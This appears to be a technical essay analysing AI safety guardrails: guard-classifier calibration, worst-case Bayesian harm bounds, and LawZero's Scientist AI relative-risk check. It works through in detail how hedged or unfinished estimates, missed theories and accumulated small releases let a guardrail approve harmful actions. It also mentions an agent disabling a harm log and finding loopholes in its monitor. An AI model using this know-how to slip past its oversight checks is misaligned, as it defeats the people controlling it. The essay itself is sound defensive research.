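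A guard can classify well and still be badly calibrated. WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safety training, but its calibration error on the same prompts was 34.9%. F1 combines the share of unsafe texts a guard catches with the share of its alarms that are right. Another guard's calibration error was 3.0% on responses from one chatbot and 30.1% on responses from another, so an operator cannot assume that calibration measured on one source of text applies to another.

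Some newer guards are better calibrated. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error of the guards compared, about 8.8%. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the strongest classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. The paper also counted wrong predictions made with more than 90% confidence, and Qwen3Guard made these at a substantially higher rate. This count is more useful for a guardrail than average calibration error, because changing the cut-off is least likely to fix these mistakes.

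Poor calibration can also make a guard withhold judgement too often. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a test in which a small guard decided a case only if its confidence exceeded a threshold, and otherwise passed it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold on development data so that the guard would decide at least 80% of cases. Without calibration training, it decided only 34% to 42% on three unfamiliar benchmarks. An operator who blocked every undecided case would therefore block more than half of the cases on those benchmarks.

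### What reasoning does to a harm classifier

Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before they give a verdict. In moderation tests, this has often produced confident mistakes, even though tracing the script replaces hedges with correct answers.

In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) compared classifiers with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning generally improved accuracy, but it also moved scores towards 0 and 1 for both right and wrong answers. They set thresholds so that a fine-tuned safety classifier would flag at most 1% of safe texts. It caught 40.0% of unsafe texts without reasoning and only 13.8% with it. With reasoning, too many safe texts scored near 1, so a threshold high enough to avoid flagging them also missed most of the unsafe texts.

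To see how this happens, Chegini and colleagues stopped the reasoning after each word or word fragment and recorded the score. One safe text started with a 9% probability of being unsafe and ended at 99%. The average score of wrongly flagged texts also rose steadily as the reasoning went on, so in the cases that went wrong, further reasoning often strengthened the mistake. Some of that rise occurs because the analysis included only safe texts that ended above 50%. The result therefore does not show that reasoning raises the scores of safe texts in general.

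The test at a 1% false-alarm rate concerns safe texts with very high scores, but a guardrail with a low cut-off is more vulnerable to harmful actions with very low scores. With reasoning on and a threshold of 50%, the fine-tuned classifier missed about 23% of unsafe texts. Most of its scores were below 10% or above 90%, so many of the missed texts probably scored below 10% and would have passed a guardrail with C at 10%.

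*When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026) reports an even stronger effect in a reasoning guard that reads images as well as text. The guard gave 99.8% of cases a score of practically 0 or 1, so moving the cut-off would gain an operator almost nothing. A guard that Na trained to give a score without reasoning had a calibration error of 4.3%. This shows that false confidence is not inevitable in harm classifiers, although Na tested only one reasoning guard and one family of benchmarks.

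A predictor that had traced every script would return only 0 and 100%, and it would be right each time, so extreme scores are not a fault in themselves. These guards' scores are a problem because they look like the results of finished computation but are often wrong.

One explanation is that standard moderation leaves little for reasoning to work out. An earlier paper, *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026), notes that a guard writes its reasoning from the same input it already had, so the reasoning adds no information about the right label and can only help by making the answer easier to compute. Na trained the same small language model on the same 127,465 examples with and without written reasoning. The F1 score was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without it. When a reasoning guard wrote its reasoning again, the majority verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. In most cases,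 the guard's answer seems to have been determined before it began to reason.

On this account, reasoning should help more when a decision takes several dependent steps. Na suggests policies with many interacting rules, or checks that require looking things up, and tracing a script seems similar. *Reasoning's Razor* offers a little evidence for this in its tests of whether classifiers can detect answers that the supplied documents do not support. On most of the datasets, reasoning lowered the share of such answers caught at a 1% false-alarm rate. But on one set of questions about Covid-19, turning on a model's reasoning raised that share from 26.6% to 70.6%, and averaging the scores with and without reasoning raised it to 79.2%.

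### Reasoning length and confidence on general questions

Researchers have also measured models' confidence on general questions, where the score is usually the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is correct. These studies don't directly test harm estimates, but they are relevant to whether more reasoning makes a model's probabilities more trustworthy. Most of the evidence comes from 2025 models, and newer ones may behave differently.

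The answer depends partly on whether the model chooses how long to reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that calibration improved as a model reasoned, but that forcing the model to continue did not necessarily improve calibration further. Even these models seldom stated a confidence below 55%. *Thinking Out Loud* (2025) found that on difficult exam questions, longer reasoning was generally associated with lower accuracy and lower stated confidence. A model that reasons longer on questions it finds hard should show this pattern. In the smaller models, calibration error rose modestly once the reasoning passed 10,000 tokens (word fragments).

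Studies that vary the amount of reasoning give a better idea of what the extra computation does. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) varied how many thinking tokens Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash could use to predict how confident experts were in scientific statements. On statements from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the model's overconfidence grew from 6 to 21.3 percentage points as the limit rose from 0 to 384 tokens. On statements about cancer hazards, it grew from 15.6 to 35.6 points by 320 tokens.

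Unlike the script, the wording of a scientific claim does not contain enough information to determine the answer, which here is how confident the experts were. A model that does not remember the evidence therefore cannot work it out by reasoning longer. The rise in confidence may show what happens when a model reasons at length about a question its data do not settle. A guardrail would face the same risk with the storm, where further reasoning should leave the estimate at 5%.

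*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, calibration error rose by 7 percentage points for OpenAI's o3-mini and by 2 for Anthropic's Claude. Since every answer in this set was wrong, any increase in confidence made calibration worse. The figures therefore do not measure the overall effect of reasoning, but they show that a model can become more confident with more reasoning while still answering incorrectly.

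*Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence* (2025) found the opposite on tasks with several correct solutions. Models with short reasoning stayed very confident as the tasks got harder and they missed more solutions, while models with long reasoning lowered their confidence and were better calibrated. Longer reasoning may help here because it gives a model more chances to find what it has left out, which a guardrail must also do when an action could go wrong in several ways.

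Some apparent signs of confidence may reflect the length of the reasoning rather than its correctness. One technique generates many chains of reasoning for the same question and discards those in which the model gave its own words low probabilities. According to *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026), much of what this filter detects is chain length, and shorter chains are more often correct. The filter may be a useful shortcut on exam questions, but in a guardrail it could favour a predictor that stopped reading a script too early over one that traced it to the end.

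## What happens when the check takes the worst plausible theory?

Averaging over theories can hide a theory that predicts a high risk. At the new site, the sturdy-grid theory gives a 2% risk per restart and the fragile-grid theory gives 20%, so the average of about 5% is wrong whichever theory is true. If the grid is fragile, a guardrail that compares the average with a cut-off C of 10% will approve restarts that carry twice the permitted risk.

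In their 2024 paper, Bengio and colleagues use a committee of wise people to explain the difficulty. Each member has a theory that fits the data equally well. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. Averaging their predictions amounts to a vote, which goes wrong when the member with the correct theory expects harm and the majority does not. The cautious alternative, called the worst-case bound, is to use the highest harm probability that any member gives, since the correct member's figure cannot be above it.

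The bound works only if the correct theory is among those the guardrail checks. Including every conceivable theory would ensure that, but the guardrail would then block nearly everything, because some theory predicts disaster for almost any action. In his February 2024 post, Bengio used "plausible" for the small fraction of theories that remain compatible with the data. He and his colleagues later proved bounds for several precise versions of this idea in a paper in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence.

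### A bound for independent data

Proposition 3.3 covers data that are independent draws from one unchanging source. The guardrail multiplies each theory's posterior by the harm probability that theory assigns to the proposed action. It then selects the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm probability as the bound.

At the new site, the posteriors after eight quiet storms are 83.5% for the sturdy grid and 16.5% for the fragile one. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of harm under that theory gives 0.835 × 2%, or 1.7%, for the sturdy grid and 0.165 × 20%, or 3.3%, for the fragile one. The fragile-grid theory has the larger product, so the bound is its harm probability of 20%, and a guardrail with C at 10% blocks the restart.

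The proposition guarantees that the bound holds for every action from some point in the data onwards. The proof is short. With independent data, the true theory τ* eventually has a higher posterior than any rival. From then on, let τ′ be the theory with the largest product, and write h for the harm probability under a theory. Then

P(τ*) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ′) × h(τ′) ≥ P(τ*) × h(τ*).

The left-hand inequality holds because τ* has at least as much weight as τ′, and the right-hand one because τ′ has the largest product. Dividing by P(τ*) gives h(τ′) ≥ h(τ*), so the bound is at least as high as the true risk.

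An operator cannot tell whether the data have reached that point. Suppose the grid is fragile but 16 storms pass without a power cut, which has a 2.8% chance of happening. The sturdy-grid theory would then have 96% of the weight and the larger product, so the bound would be 2% even though the true risk is 20%.

The wait also depends on how different the theories' predictions are. Bengio and colleagues note that each observation raises the log-odds of the true theory over a rival, on average, by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how differently the two theories predict the data. If the grid fails in 2% of storms, it typically takes about 20 storms to reach odds of 20 to 1 against a theory that predicts 20%, but about 1,500 against one that predicts 3%. Two theories can predict nearly the same observations and still give different probabilities of harm for an action that nobody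 has tried.

### Data that depend on the agent's actions

An agent's choices affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent draws, and the posterior may never settle on the true theory. Even so, exact Bayesian reasoning rarely gives the true theory a very low weight.

By Proposition 4.2, for any δ between 0 and 1, the true theory's posterior has a probability of at least 1 − δ of never falling below δ times its prior. For example, if the prior is 50% and δ is 10%, the posterior has at least a 90% chance of never falling below 5%.

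The proof uses W = 1 ÷ P(τ*), the inverse of the true theory's posterior, and shows that W does not rise on average. Suppose the grid is sturdy and both theories start at 50%, so W is 2. A quiet storm (98% chance) lowers W to about 1.82, and a power cut (2% chance) raises it to 11. The average is 0.98 × 1.82 + 0.02 × 11, which is still 2.

The same thing happens with any set of theories. Write P(τ) for the weight a theory has before the next observation z. Bayes' rule gives the new value of W, and its average under the true theory is

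the sum over z of P(z | τ*) × [the sum over τ of P(τ) × P(z | τ)] ÷ [P(τ*) × P(z | τ*)].

The factor P(z | τ*) cancels because the true theory generates the observation with that probability and Bayes' rule divides by it. The remaining terms add up to 1 ÷ P(τ*), the old value of W, or to slightly less if the true theory rules out some observations.

Mathematicians call a quantity like W, which does not rise on average, a supermartingale. Bengio and colleagues compare W to the price of a share that nobody can expect to profit from. If the share had more than a 10% chance of ever rising tenfold, a buyer could profit on average by selling when it did, so the chance must be 10% or less. Jean Ville proved the general inequality in 1939. Applied to W, it means the true theory's posterior has at most a 10% chance of ever falling to a tenth of its prior.

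Proposition 4.3 turns this into what the paper calls a weak harm bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk is never above

the largest value of P(τ | D) × h(τ) over all theories, divided by δ × P(τ*),

where P(τ*) is the true theory's prior. At the new site, the largest product is 3.3%. With δ at 10% and a prior of one half, the bound is 3.3% ÷ 0.05, or 66%, although even the pessimistic theory gives only 20%. With 1,024 equally likely theories, the divisor is about one ten-thousandth, and the bound exceeds 100% unless every product is tiny. As the paper acknowledges, the result can therefore be weaker than the trivial fact that no probability exceeds 1.

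### The plausible set

The stronger result restricts the guardrail to a set of plausible theories. The theories are ranked by posterior, largest first, with a running total. A theory is in the set if its posterior is at least α times the running total, including its own posterior. The posteriors shrink and the total grows down the list, so once one theory fails this test, every later one does too. When α is 1, only the most probable theory qualifies. A smaller α admits more theories, but the set is always finite.

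Under Proposition 4.5, if α < δ × P(τ*), then with probability at least 1 − δ, the highest harm probability in this plausible set is at least as high as the true risk, for every action and at all times. The proof needs only Proposition 4.2, which implies that, with the same probability, the true theory's posterior stays at or above δ × P(τ*) and therefore above α. Since the running total cannot exceed 1, the true theory is then always in the set, and the maximum over the set is at least its harm probability.

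The lower the true theory's prior, the smaller α must be for the guarantee to hold. If the true theory has a prior of one half, α = 0.05 gives a guarantee only for δ above 10%. If 1,024 theories have equal priors, a guarantee with δ at 10% needs α below about one ten-thousandth. If the true theory is a 100-bit program with a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the same δ needs α below about 8 × 10⁻³². An operator who does not know which theory is true does not know its prior either, and so cannot be sure that α is small enough.

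Lowering α to be safe can make the check block more harmless actions, because each extra theory can only raise the maximum harm probability or leave it unchanged. Bengio and colleagues point out that some simple theories may treat harmless actions as harmful and still be consistent with an arbitrarily large dataset, so they could stay in the set forever.

The same persistence is useful when the data cannot separate a safe reading of "harm" from a dangerous one. The paper considers two theories, one in which H means that harm has occurred and one in which it means that someone has recorded harm. They make identical predictions as long as the recording works, so their relative weights stay at their prior values. Suppose the "occurred" theory has 10% of the weight and an agent proposes to disable the log. If that theory gives the action a 95% harm probability and the "recorded" theory gives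 it 0, the average is 9.5%, and a plain guardrail with C at 10% approves the action. A worst-case guardrail that keeps both theories refuses it. The guardrail has to block the first attempt, because a tampered log would count as evidence for the "recorded" theory.

### What δ covers

The margin δ allows for unlucky data. Bengio and colleagues show with an example that the margin cannot be much smaller in general. In their example, the first observation has a 10% chance under the true theory but is certain under a rival, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. If the observation occurs, the true theory's weight drops, and later data cannot restore it. With a prior of 10%, the weight falls to 1.1%, close to the 1% limit that Proposition 4.2 sets for δ = 10%.

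Errors of computation can invalidate the proof, because its cancellation requires the predictor to divide by exactly the probability with which the true theory generates each observation. Suppose a predictor counts every storm twice, for example because it treats two log entries for the same event as separate storms. In the sturdy-grid example, a quiet storm then lowers W from 2 to about 1.67, but a power cut raises it to 101. The average after a storm is 3.65, which is higher than 2, so Ville's inequality no longer limits how often the true theory loses nearly all its weight.

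Learning too slowly does not break the guarantee in this way. If the predictor gives each storm half its proper influence, by taking the square root of each likelihood, the average of W falls from 2 to 1.95. Hölder's inequality extends this to any theories and any fixed fraction between 0 and 1. If the predictor did not use its data at all, every theory would stay at its prior. The true theory would then never leave the set if α met the condition, so the bound would hold, though the guardrail might block a great deal.

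Hermans and colleagues found that every method they tested was overconfident on at least one problem, which suggests that approximate predictors don't always err by gaining confidence too slowly.

The two kinds of failure also accumulate differently. The 1 − δ guarantee applies to the whole history at once, however many actions the agent proposes, but a predictor can make a new approximation error at every decision. If it has a one in 1,000 chance of a serious error each time, it will make about ten such errors in 10,000 actions on average, and choosing a smaller δ will not reduce that number.

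The paper assumes access to a Bayesian oracle, a system that can infer the posterior and estimate harm probabilities. A co-author who reposted Bengio's summary of the paper on an online forum agrees in a comment that obtaining one is probably the hard part. The co-author describes the aim as a safety case that involves proofs, which is less than a formal proof of safety.

### Four places for unfinished computation

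To apply Proposition 4.5, a predictor has to weigh the theories, decide which belong to the plausible set, work out what each one implies for the action, and find the highest result. It may leave any of these tasks unfinished.

The posterior weights affect the bound only by determining which theories are in the set. Many errors in the weights are therefore harmless, but a small error near the cutoff can change the bound greatly. Suppose α is 0.05 and the least probable of three theories gives a harm probability of 60%, while the others give at most 2%. If that theory's weight drops from 5.1% to 4.9%, it leaves the set and the worst-case bound falls from 60% to at most 2%. The weighted average changes by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

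Building the set of plausible theories is also difficult because the predictor has to find theories before it can rank them. The comparison with the running total uses only relative weights, so the intractable denominator of Bayes' rule cancels out, but a theory that the predictor never generates cannot enter the set. Bengio and colleagues say that approximating the set is "much more difficult" than approximating the posterior alone. One reason is that sampling can miss theories. If a predictor draws 20 theories at random according to their posterior, it will miss a theory with 5% of the weight about 36% of the time. For a theory with one ten-thousandth of the weight, it needs about 30,000 draws to have a 95% chance of seeing it. The worst-case bound may depend entirely on such a theory, even though omitting it would hardly change an average.

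Computing each theory's harm forecast also takes work, such as running a long simulation or tracing a program. The 2024 formulas leave out this work by taking h(τ) as given.

The predictor has to search the set for the theory that gives the highest harm probability. If it stops early, it returns the highest value found so far, which is never above the true maximum, so stopping early can only push the guardrail towards approval. Suppose the set has 1,000 theories, ten of which give a harm probability above C, and the predictor has time to check 100 at random. It misses all ten about 35% of the time.

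Noise in the forecasts has the opposite effect. Suppose 100 plausible theories all imply a 5% risk, and the predictor estimates each theory's forecast from its own 100 simulated outcomes. Each estimate has only about a 1.1% chance of exceeding 10%, but the guardrail uses the highest of the hundred, and the chance that at least one exceeds 10% is about 68%. With C at 10%, the guardrail would usually refuse the action even though its risk is 5% under every theory. The average of the same estimates would almost never exceed the cut-off.

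### Three theories and one action

A small example shows how these errors change decisions. An agent proposes to delete a folder of temporary files. On theory A, nothing else uses the folder, and the harm probability is 1%. On theory B, a weekly report reads the files but can rebuild them, and the harm probability is 2%. On theory D, the billing system reads them every night, and the harm probability is 60%. (D here is a theory, not the data.) The guardrail uses α = 0.05 and C = 10%.

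Suppose the exact posterior weights are 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. Theory B qualifies because 0.08 is more than 0.05 × 0.98, but Theory D does not because 0.02 is less than 0.05 × 1. The worst-case bound is therefore 2%, and the guardrail should approve. A predictor that has used only part of its data might return flatter weights of 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15. Theory D then qualifies, so the bound rises to 60% and the guardrail refuses. The operator faces a delay that a finished computation would have avoided.

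With exact weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 for theories A, B and D, D belongs in the plausible set and the guardrail should refuse the action. If an overconfident predictor instead returns 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, D drops out of the set. B does too, because 0.04 is less than 0.05 × 0.99. Only A remains, so the bound on harm is 1% and the guardrail approves the action, even though D gives it a 60% chance of causing harm.

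The check can also fail when the weights are correct. Suppose they are still 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so that D is in the set, but the predictor has not finished working out what D implies. It has worked out that the billing system reads the folder, but not that tonight's run will fail without it, and it returns 5%, the usual rate of harm for deletions of this kind. The bound is then 5%, so the guardrail approves the deletion.

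The table compares the worst-case bound with the plain average and with the rule from Proposition 3.3, which uses the harm probability of the theory with the largest product.

| Weights of A, B and D | Forecast under D | Plain average | Rule from Proposition 3.3 | Plausible set | Worst-case bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact: 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 60% | 2.3%, approve | 60%, refuse | A, B | 2%, approve |
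| Flattened: 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 60% | 10.1%, refuse | 60%, refuse | A, B, D | 60%, refuse |
| Exact: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 60% | 7.1%, approve | 60%, refuse | A, B, D | 60%, refuse |
| Overconfident: 0.95, 0.04, 0.01 | 60% | 1.6%, approve | 1%, approve | A | 1%, approve |
| Exact: 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | Cut short at 5% | 1.6%, approve | 1%, approve | A, B, D | 5%, approve |

The flattened weights produce the safer mistake, but a predictor that has not used its data may fall back on the prior instead. If theory D had a prior of 0.01 and the data raised it to 0.10, a predictor that ignored the data would leave D out and approve. This can happen only because α is 0.05. An α that met the condition in Proposition 4.5 for theory D would be below 0.01, so D would qualify on its prior alone. An operator who raises α to get useful work out of the agent therefore gives up some protection against unfinished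 computation as well as against unlucky data.

Lowering α can correct for errors in the weights if their size has a known limit. If the computed weight of the true theory is never less than a tenth of its exact posterior, dividing α by ten restores the guarantee. In the overconfident case, α would become 0.005, theory D would qualify with its weight of 0.01, and the guardrail would refuse. But nobody knows such a limit for a large neural network, and no divisor is large enough if the network gives the true theory a weight of zero.

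### Doubt inside a theory

Unfinished forecasts, like the one under theory D, limit the whole method, and the maintenance script shows this more clearly. The predictor has the script's text, so the contents are the same under all its theories. If it has not traced the script under any of them, it gives the usual 5% under each. The highest estimate is then 5%, so a worst-case guardrail with C at 10% approves the script, just as the plain rule does.

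Taking the maximum protects against disagreement between theories, but not against uncertainty they all share. Each forecast is already an average over the outcomes that the predictor has not ruled out, so a worst-case bound made from these forecasts can look cautious when it is only a typical rate.

The result depends on how the predictor represents its doubt. Suppose it treats "the script deletes the backups" and "the script leaves them alone" as rival theories, with weights of 0.05 and 0.95. With α at 0.05, the deletion theory just qualifies as plausible. It assigns harm a probability of 100%, so the guardrail refuses. An exact reasoner would give one of the theories no weight, because the text of the script contradicts it. Keeping both resembles Ian Hacking's proposal to count a claim as possible if a person does not yet know it to be false.

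This makes the check more cautious about unfinished work, but its result depends on arbitrary details. If only 4% of such scripts deleted backups, the deletion theory would not qualify, and the bound would drop from 100% to 0. The propositions do not show which form to use, because they concern exact posteriors, where the choice does not arise.

### The exploding-machine experiment

The exploding-machine simulation tested two guardrails besides the plain average and the one that knows the hidden list. One uses the worst-case bound from Proposition 4.5. The other follows Proposition 3.3, which assumes independent data, although the game's data are not independent. If a guardrail rejects all ten options, the game ends.

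The worst-case guardrail rarely rejected anything when α was close to 1, and the machine exploded often. When α was close to 0, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so explosions and rewards were both low. This remained true at larger values of C, because the highest estimate in a big plausible set tends to overstate the true risk. At intermediate values of α, the results were similar to those of the plain average. At some settings, the worst-case guardrail had both lower rewards and more explosions than the plain average. The guardrail based on Proposition 3.3 was about as conservative as the worst-case guardrail with a low α.

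Bengio and colleagues also measured how often the worst-case bound was at least as high as the true risk, over 10,000 games in which the agent acted at random and nothing stopped it. The theory guarantees a frequency of at least 1 − α ÷ P(τ*). With 1,024 equally likely lists, this minimum is about 90% for α = 0.0001, but it falls below zero for any α above roughly 0.001, so any frequency would satisfy the guarantee. For larger α, the observed frequency was well above the guaranteed minimum.

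The high overall success rate came from less dangerous actions. For actions with a true harm probability of 50%, the bound with a large α was usually too low. An operator who checked only the overall rate could miss that the guardrail was failing on the actions it most needed to block.

These results don't test unfinished computation, because the game is small enough for a computer to do every calculation exactly, as Bengio notes. That includes the weights, the forecasts and the search. Each forecast is a simple formula, because rewards follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around the average that the theory implies. If that average is one unit below the explosion level, the harm probability is 16%. The computer can find the maximum by checking every theory in the set. The paper describes one approximation, but the researchers used it to choose the explosion level, which is part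 of the game's rules and not the guardrail's reasoning.

A test of unfinished computation would have to restrict the guardrail, for instance by letting it evaluate only 50 of the 1,024 lists at each step. If the guardrail drew those 50 at random, they would include the correct list about 5% of the time.

### What a real guardrail would still need

Bengio and colleagues propose amortised inference for estimating posteriors, but this addresses only the weights. They list approximation error as a separate open problem, because a neural network's estimates can be fragile and an agent might learn to find loopholes in them.

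Bengio makes a similar separation in the abstract for his talk *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*. He asks what could go wrong with a perfect posterior if the true theory is in the minority about harm, which is the problem the worst-case bound addresses. He then asks whether training a network to approximate the posterior could introduce an optimistic bias about harm. The propositions don't protect against that bias, because it lowers the harm estimates from which the guardrail takes its maximum.

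Theories of the whole world may also be too large to handle. The 2024 paper suggests looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, like the cautious stories people tell about what could go wrong before they take a risk. Such bounds could also relax the requirement that some theory in the set be correct about everything. An example in the paper's appendix shows why that requirement matters. Suppose a coin is fair, but the only theories available are that it lands heads 60% of the time or 40% of the time. Each head multiplies the odds of the first theory by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Over time the surplus of heads wanders arbitrarily far in both directions, so an exact reasoner becomes almost certain of one wrong theory, then of the other, and never settles.

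Searching for a cautious theory is also a problem because the agent must wait while an optimisation runs. The paper suggests sampling theories at a low "temperature", a setting that concentrates the samples on the highest-scoring candidates. One could score each theory by multiplying its weight by its harm probability. With weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 in the folder example, sampling in proportion to these scores would select theory D about 85% of the time. Halving the temperature, which squares the scores, would raise that to 98%.

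However, the search depends on the forecasts available to it. If the predictor stopped computing the forecast under theory D early, at 5%, theory A has the highest score. Sampling would select D about 31% of the time, and halving the temperature would lower that to 28%. Less of the search would then go to D, the theory whose consequences most need working out.

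## What does the 2026 Scientist AI guardrail do with limited computation?

The Scientist AI guardrail in Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper averages over theories rather than searching for the worst plausible one. It estimates the probability of harm twice, once for releasing an output and once for withholding it, and acts on the difference. Unfinished computation can make the guardrail too strict or too lenient, depending on which estimate it distorts. If it distorts both in the same way, the difference can fail to show a real danger.

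### The Predictor and the Explainer

The guardrail relies on a neural network called the Predictor, which takes two statements and returns the probability that one is true given the other. Training pushes its answers towards the target posterior. The training data separate facts, such as measurements and the outputs of executed programs, from claims. A sentence from a website is recorded as something a particular source wrote, and the Predictor has to estimate whether it is true.

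Bengio told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that safety would follow if developers could build honesty into an AI. But a guardrail's honest answer may still come from an unfinished computation. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a non-technical overview from LawZero, gives "Will executing this source code pose a security risk?" as an example of a guardrail question. The maintenance script raises nearly the same question, and a predictor that has not traced the script can honestly report only a 5% probability of harm.

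The overview also states that when two theories fit all past observations equally well, the system should average across them and not look for an experiment that would decide between them. If the data already contradict one of the theories but nobody has worked that out, the average is only a hedge between them.

The Explainer is meant to do some of this missing work by proposing sets of statements for the Predictor to score and average over. Suppose an agent again wants to delete the folder of temporary files, and the Explainer proposes the statement "the billing system reads this folder tonight". The Predictor gives the statement a probability of 30%. It estimates the probability of harm after deletion as 64% if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The averaged harm probability is 0.30 × 64% + 0.70 × 1%, or about 20%. If the agent doesn't delete the folder, the harm probability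 is 1% whether or not the statement is true.

Bengio and colleagues describe the Explainer as a way to compute more efficiently, not as an independent source of truth, because the Predictor scores everything the Explainer proposes. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in which a limited but trusted verifier checks arguments from a powerful but untrusted prover.

The comparison with a prover and verifier gives more reassurance about bad arguments than about missing ones, because a verifier can reject a faulty proof but cannot supply one that the prover never offered. If the Explainer never mentions the billing system, averaging over more samples only gives a more precise estimate of the same noncommittal probability.

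### Comparing release with abstention

The guardrail measures risk in log-odds. If an event has probability p, its log-odds are ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), which is 0 at 50% and negative below that. The rule in Definition 5.11 of the 2026 paper comes down to this calculation:

rise = log-odds of harm if the output is released − log-odds of harm if the system abstains.

The guardrail withholds the output if the rise in estimated harm probability reaches the relative threshold k. Both estimates use the same context. The Predictor treats the release as an outside intervention, so it estimates what the release would cause and does not use it as evidence about the past.

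In the paper's formal model, the output is a prediction, and publishing it can change what it predicts. For example, a forecast of a fuel shortage may send drivers to the pumps. A layer of auditable code called the Scaffold therefore searches for a number that the Predictor would still give after accounting for the effect of publishing it, and the guardrail checks that number. LawZero plans to apply the same kind of check to the actions of other developers' agents, as in the folder example.

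With k = 1, the rule allows an output to multiply the odds of harm by up to about 2.7. If the probability of harm under abstention is 0.1%, the limit under release is about 0.27%. At 1% the limit is 2.7%, and at 50% it is 73%. The rule is therefore very strict when harm is unlikely and permissive when harm is already likely.

The relative rule has an advantage over a fixed cut-off when doing nothing is dangerous. Suppose an overheating server has a 30% chance of causing damage, and shutting it down would lower the chance to 10%. A fixed cut-off of C = 5% blocks the shutdown because 10% is above the limit. The relative rule allows it because the log-odds of harm fall by about 1.3.

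The relative rule can also respond to a minority theory without taking a maximum. In the earlier example of an agent that proposed to disable a log, the average harm probability was 9.5%, which passes a 10% cut-off. If the harm probability under abstention were 0.1%, the rise would be about 4.7, and a guardrail with k = 1 would refuse.

### Hedges that cancel and hedges that block

The 2026 paper does not work through how hedged estimates from the Predictor affect this rule, but the effects follow from the definition. In the folder example, the target values are 20% if the deletion goes ahead and 1% if it does not. The table gives the rise for several ways of estimating these two values.

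| How the Predictor estimates the two sides | Harm if released | Harm if withheld | Rise in log-odds | Decision with k = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the targets | 20% | 1% | 3.2 | Withhold |
| Same hedge on both sides | 5% | 5% | 0 | Release |
| Hedge on the release side only | 50% | 1% | 4.6 | Withhold |
| Hedge on the abstention side only | 20% | 10% | 0.8 | Release |
| Both log-odds too high by 1 | 40% | 2.7% | 3.2 | Withhold |

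If the Predictor cannot trace how the deletion would affect the billing system, it may return the usual harm rate of 5% for both questions. The guardrail subtracts one estimate from the other, finds no added risk, and releases the output. This happens for any k above zero. A fixed cut-off of 2% would have blocked the deletion, because the 5% estimate is above it.

A hedge on the release side alone has the opposite effect. The Predictor may correctly give a low probability of harm without the deletion but, unable to predict what the deletion would do, return 50% for harm with it. The guardrail then withholds the deletion, which is correct here, but it would also withhold a harmless deletion that produced the same two estimates.

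Hedging only the abstention estimate makes the guardrail lenient. This could happen when the consequences of abstaining are harder to predict than those of the output, for example because a user who gets no answer will try something else. Raising the abstention estimate from 1% to 10% reduces the apparent rise from 3.2 to 0.8, which is low enough for the guardrail to release the output.

The last row shows why comparing two estimates can still help. If the Predictor overstates the log-odds of harm by the same amount in both estimates, subtracting one from the other cancels the error and gives the correct difference. Subtraction can't correct a shared hedge, which replaces both estimates with the same number and so erases the difference between them.

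Cancellation is complete only if the Predictor treats release and abstention as the same case. A better predictor would at least assign releases a higher average risk. Suppose 1,000 outputs each leave a 1% chance of harm if withheld. Releasing any of 20 of them would raise that chance to 20%, and releasing any of the other 980 would not change it. If the Predictor cannot distinguish the two groups, its best estimate of the chance of harm from releasing any one output is the average, 1.38%. The log-odds of harm rise by only 0.33, so the guardrail releases all 1,000, including the 20 dangerous ones. If 100 of the outputs were dangerous, the average would be 2.9%, the log-odds would rise by 1.08, and the guardrail would withhold all 1,000.

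A fixed cut-off makes the same two errors with scripts, but the relative rule depends on how the group's average compares with the risk of abstaining.

The Explainer can restore the difference if it proposes the right statement often enough. Suppose every set of statements that mentions the billing system leads to estimates of 20% and 1%, and every other set leads to 5% and 5%. If one set in ten mentions it, averaging with the other nine gives 6.5% and 4.6%, so the rise is only about 0.37 and the guardrail releases the output. It withholds the output only if about 31% or more of the sets mention the billing system.

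Shared hedges are most likely when an output has a small or delayed influence on a large event. The paper's examples of H include an AI system escaping human oversight and a single actor accumulating too much economic or political power. Many things could contribute to such an event over several years. A predictor may estimate the event's overall probability reasonably well but be unable to work out how much one answer contributes to it. In that case, both estimates in the comparison will be nearly the same.

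Rounding can have a similar effect. In the formal model, the Predictor's outputs have a fixed number of binary digits. With ten digits, the smallest step is about 0.1%, so a rise from one in a million to one in 10,000 would not show up, even though it is an increase of 4.6 in log-odds. Developers could easily fix this by using more digits or storing the log-odds directly, but a hedge is harder to fix.

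Small effects also matter because they can accumulate. Ten releases that each raise the log-odds of harm by 0.9 would all pass with k = 1, but if their effects added up, they would raise the probability of harm from 1% to almost 99%. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that releases that are acceptable individually may be unacceptable together. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the releases, once someone has established how individual effects combine.

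A budget requires more computation. If effects add, a total rise of 1 percentage point spread evenly over 100 releases allows 0.01 percentage points for each. Starting from a harm probability of 1%, the Predictor would have to distinguish 1.00% from 1.01%. With independent simulated outcomes, it would need about 4 million for each estimate to reduce the typical error to half that gap. Reusing the same simulated circumstances for both estimates could reduce the number, but only if the simulation includes how the output causes harm.

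### What epistemic caution rules out

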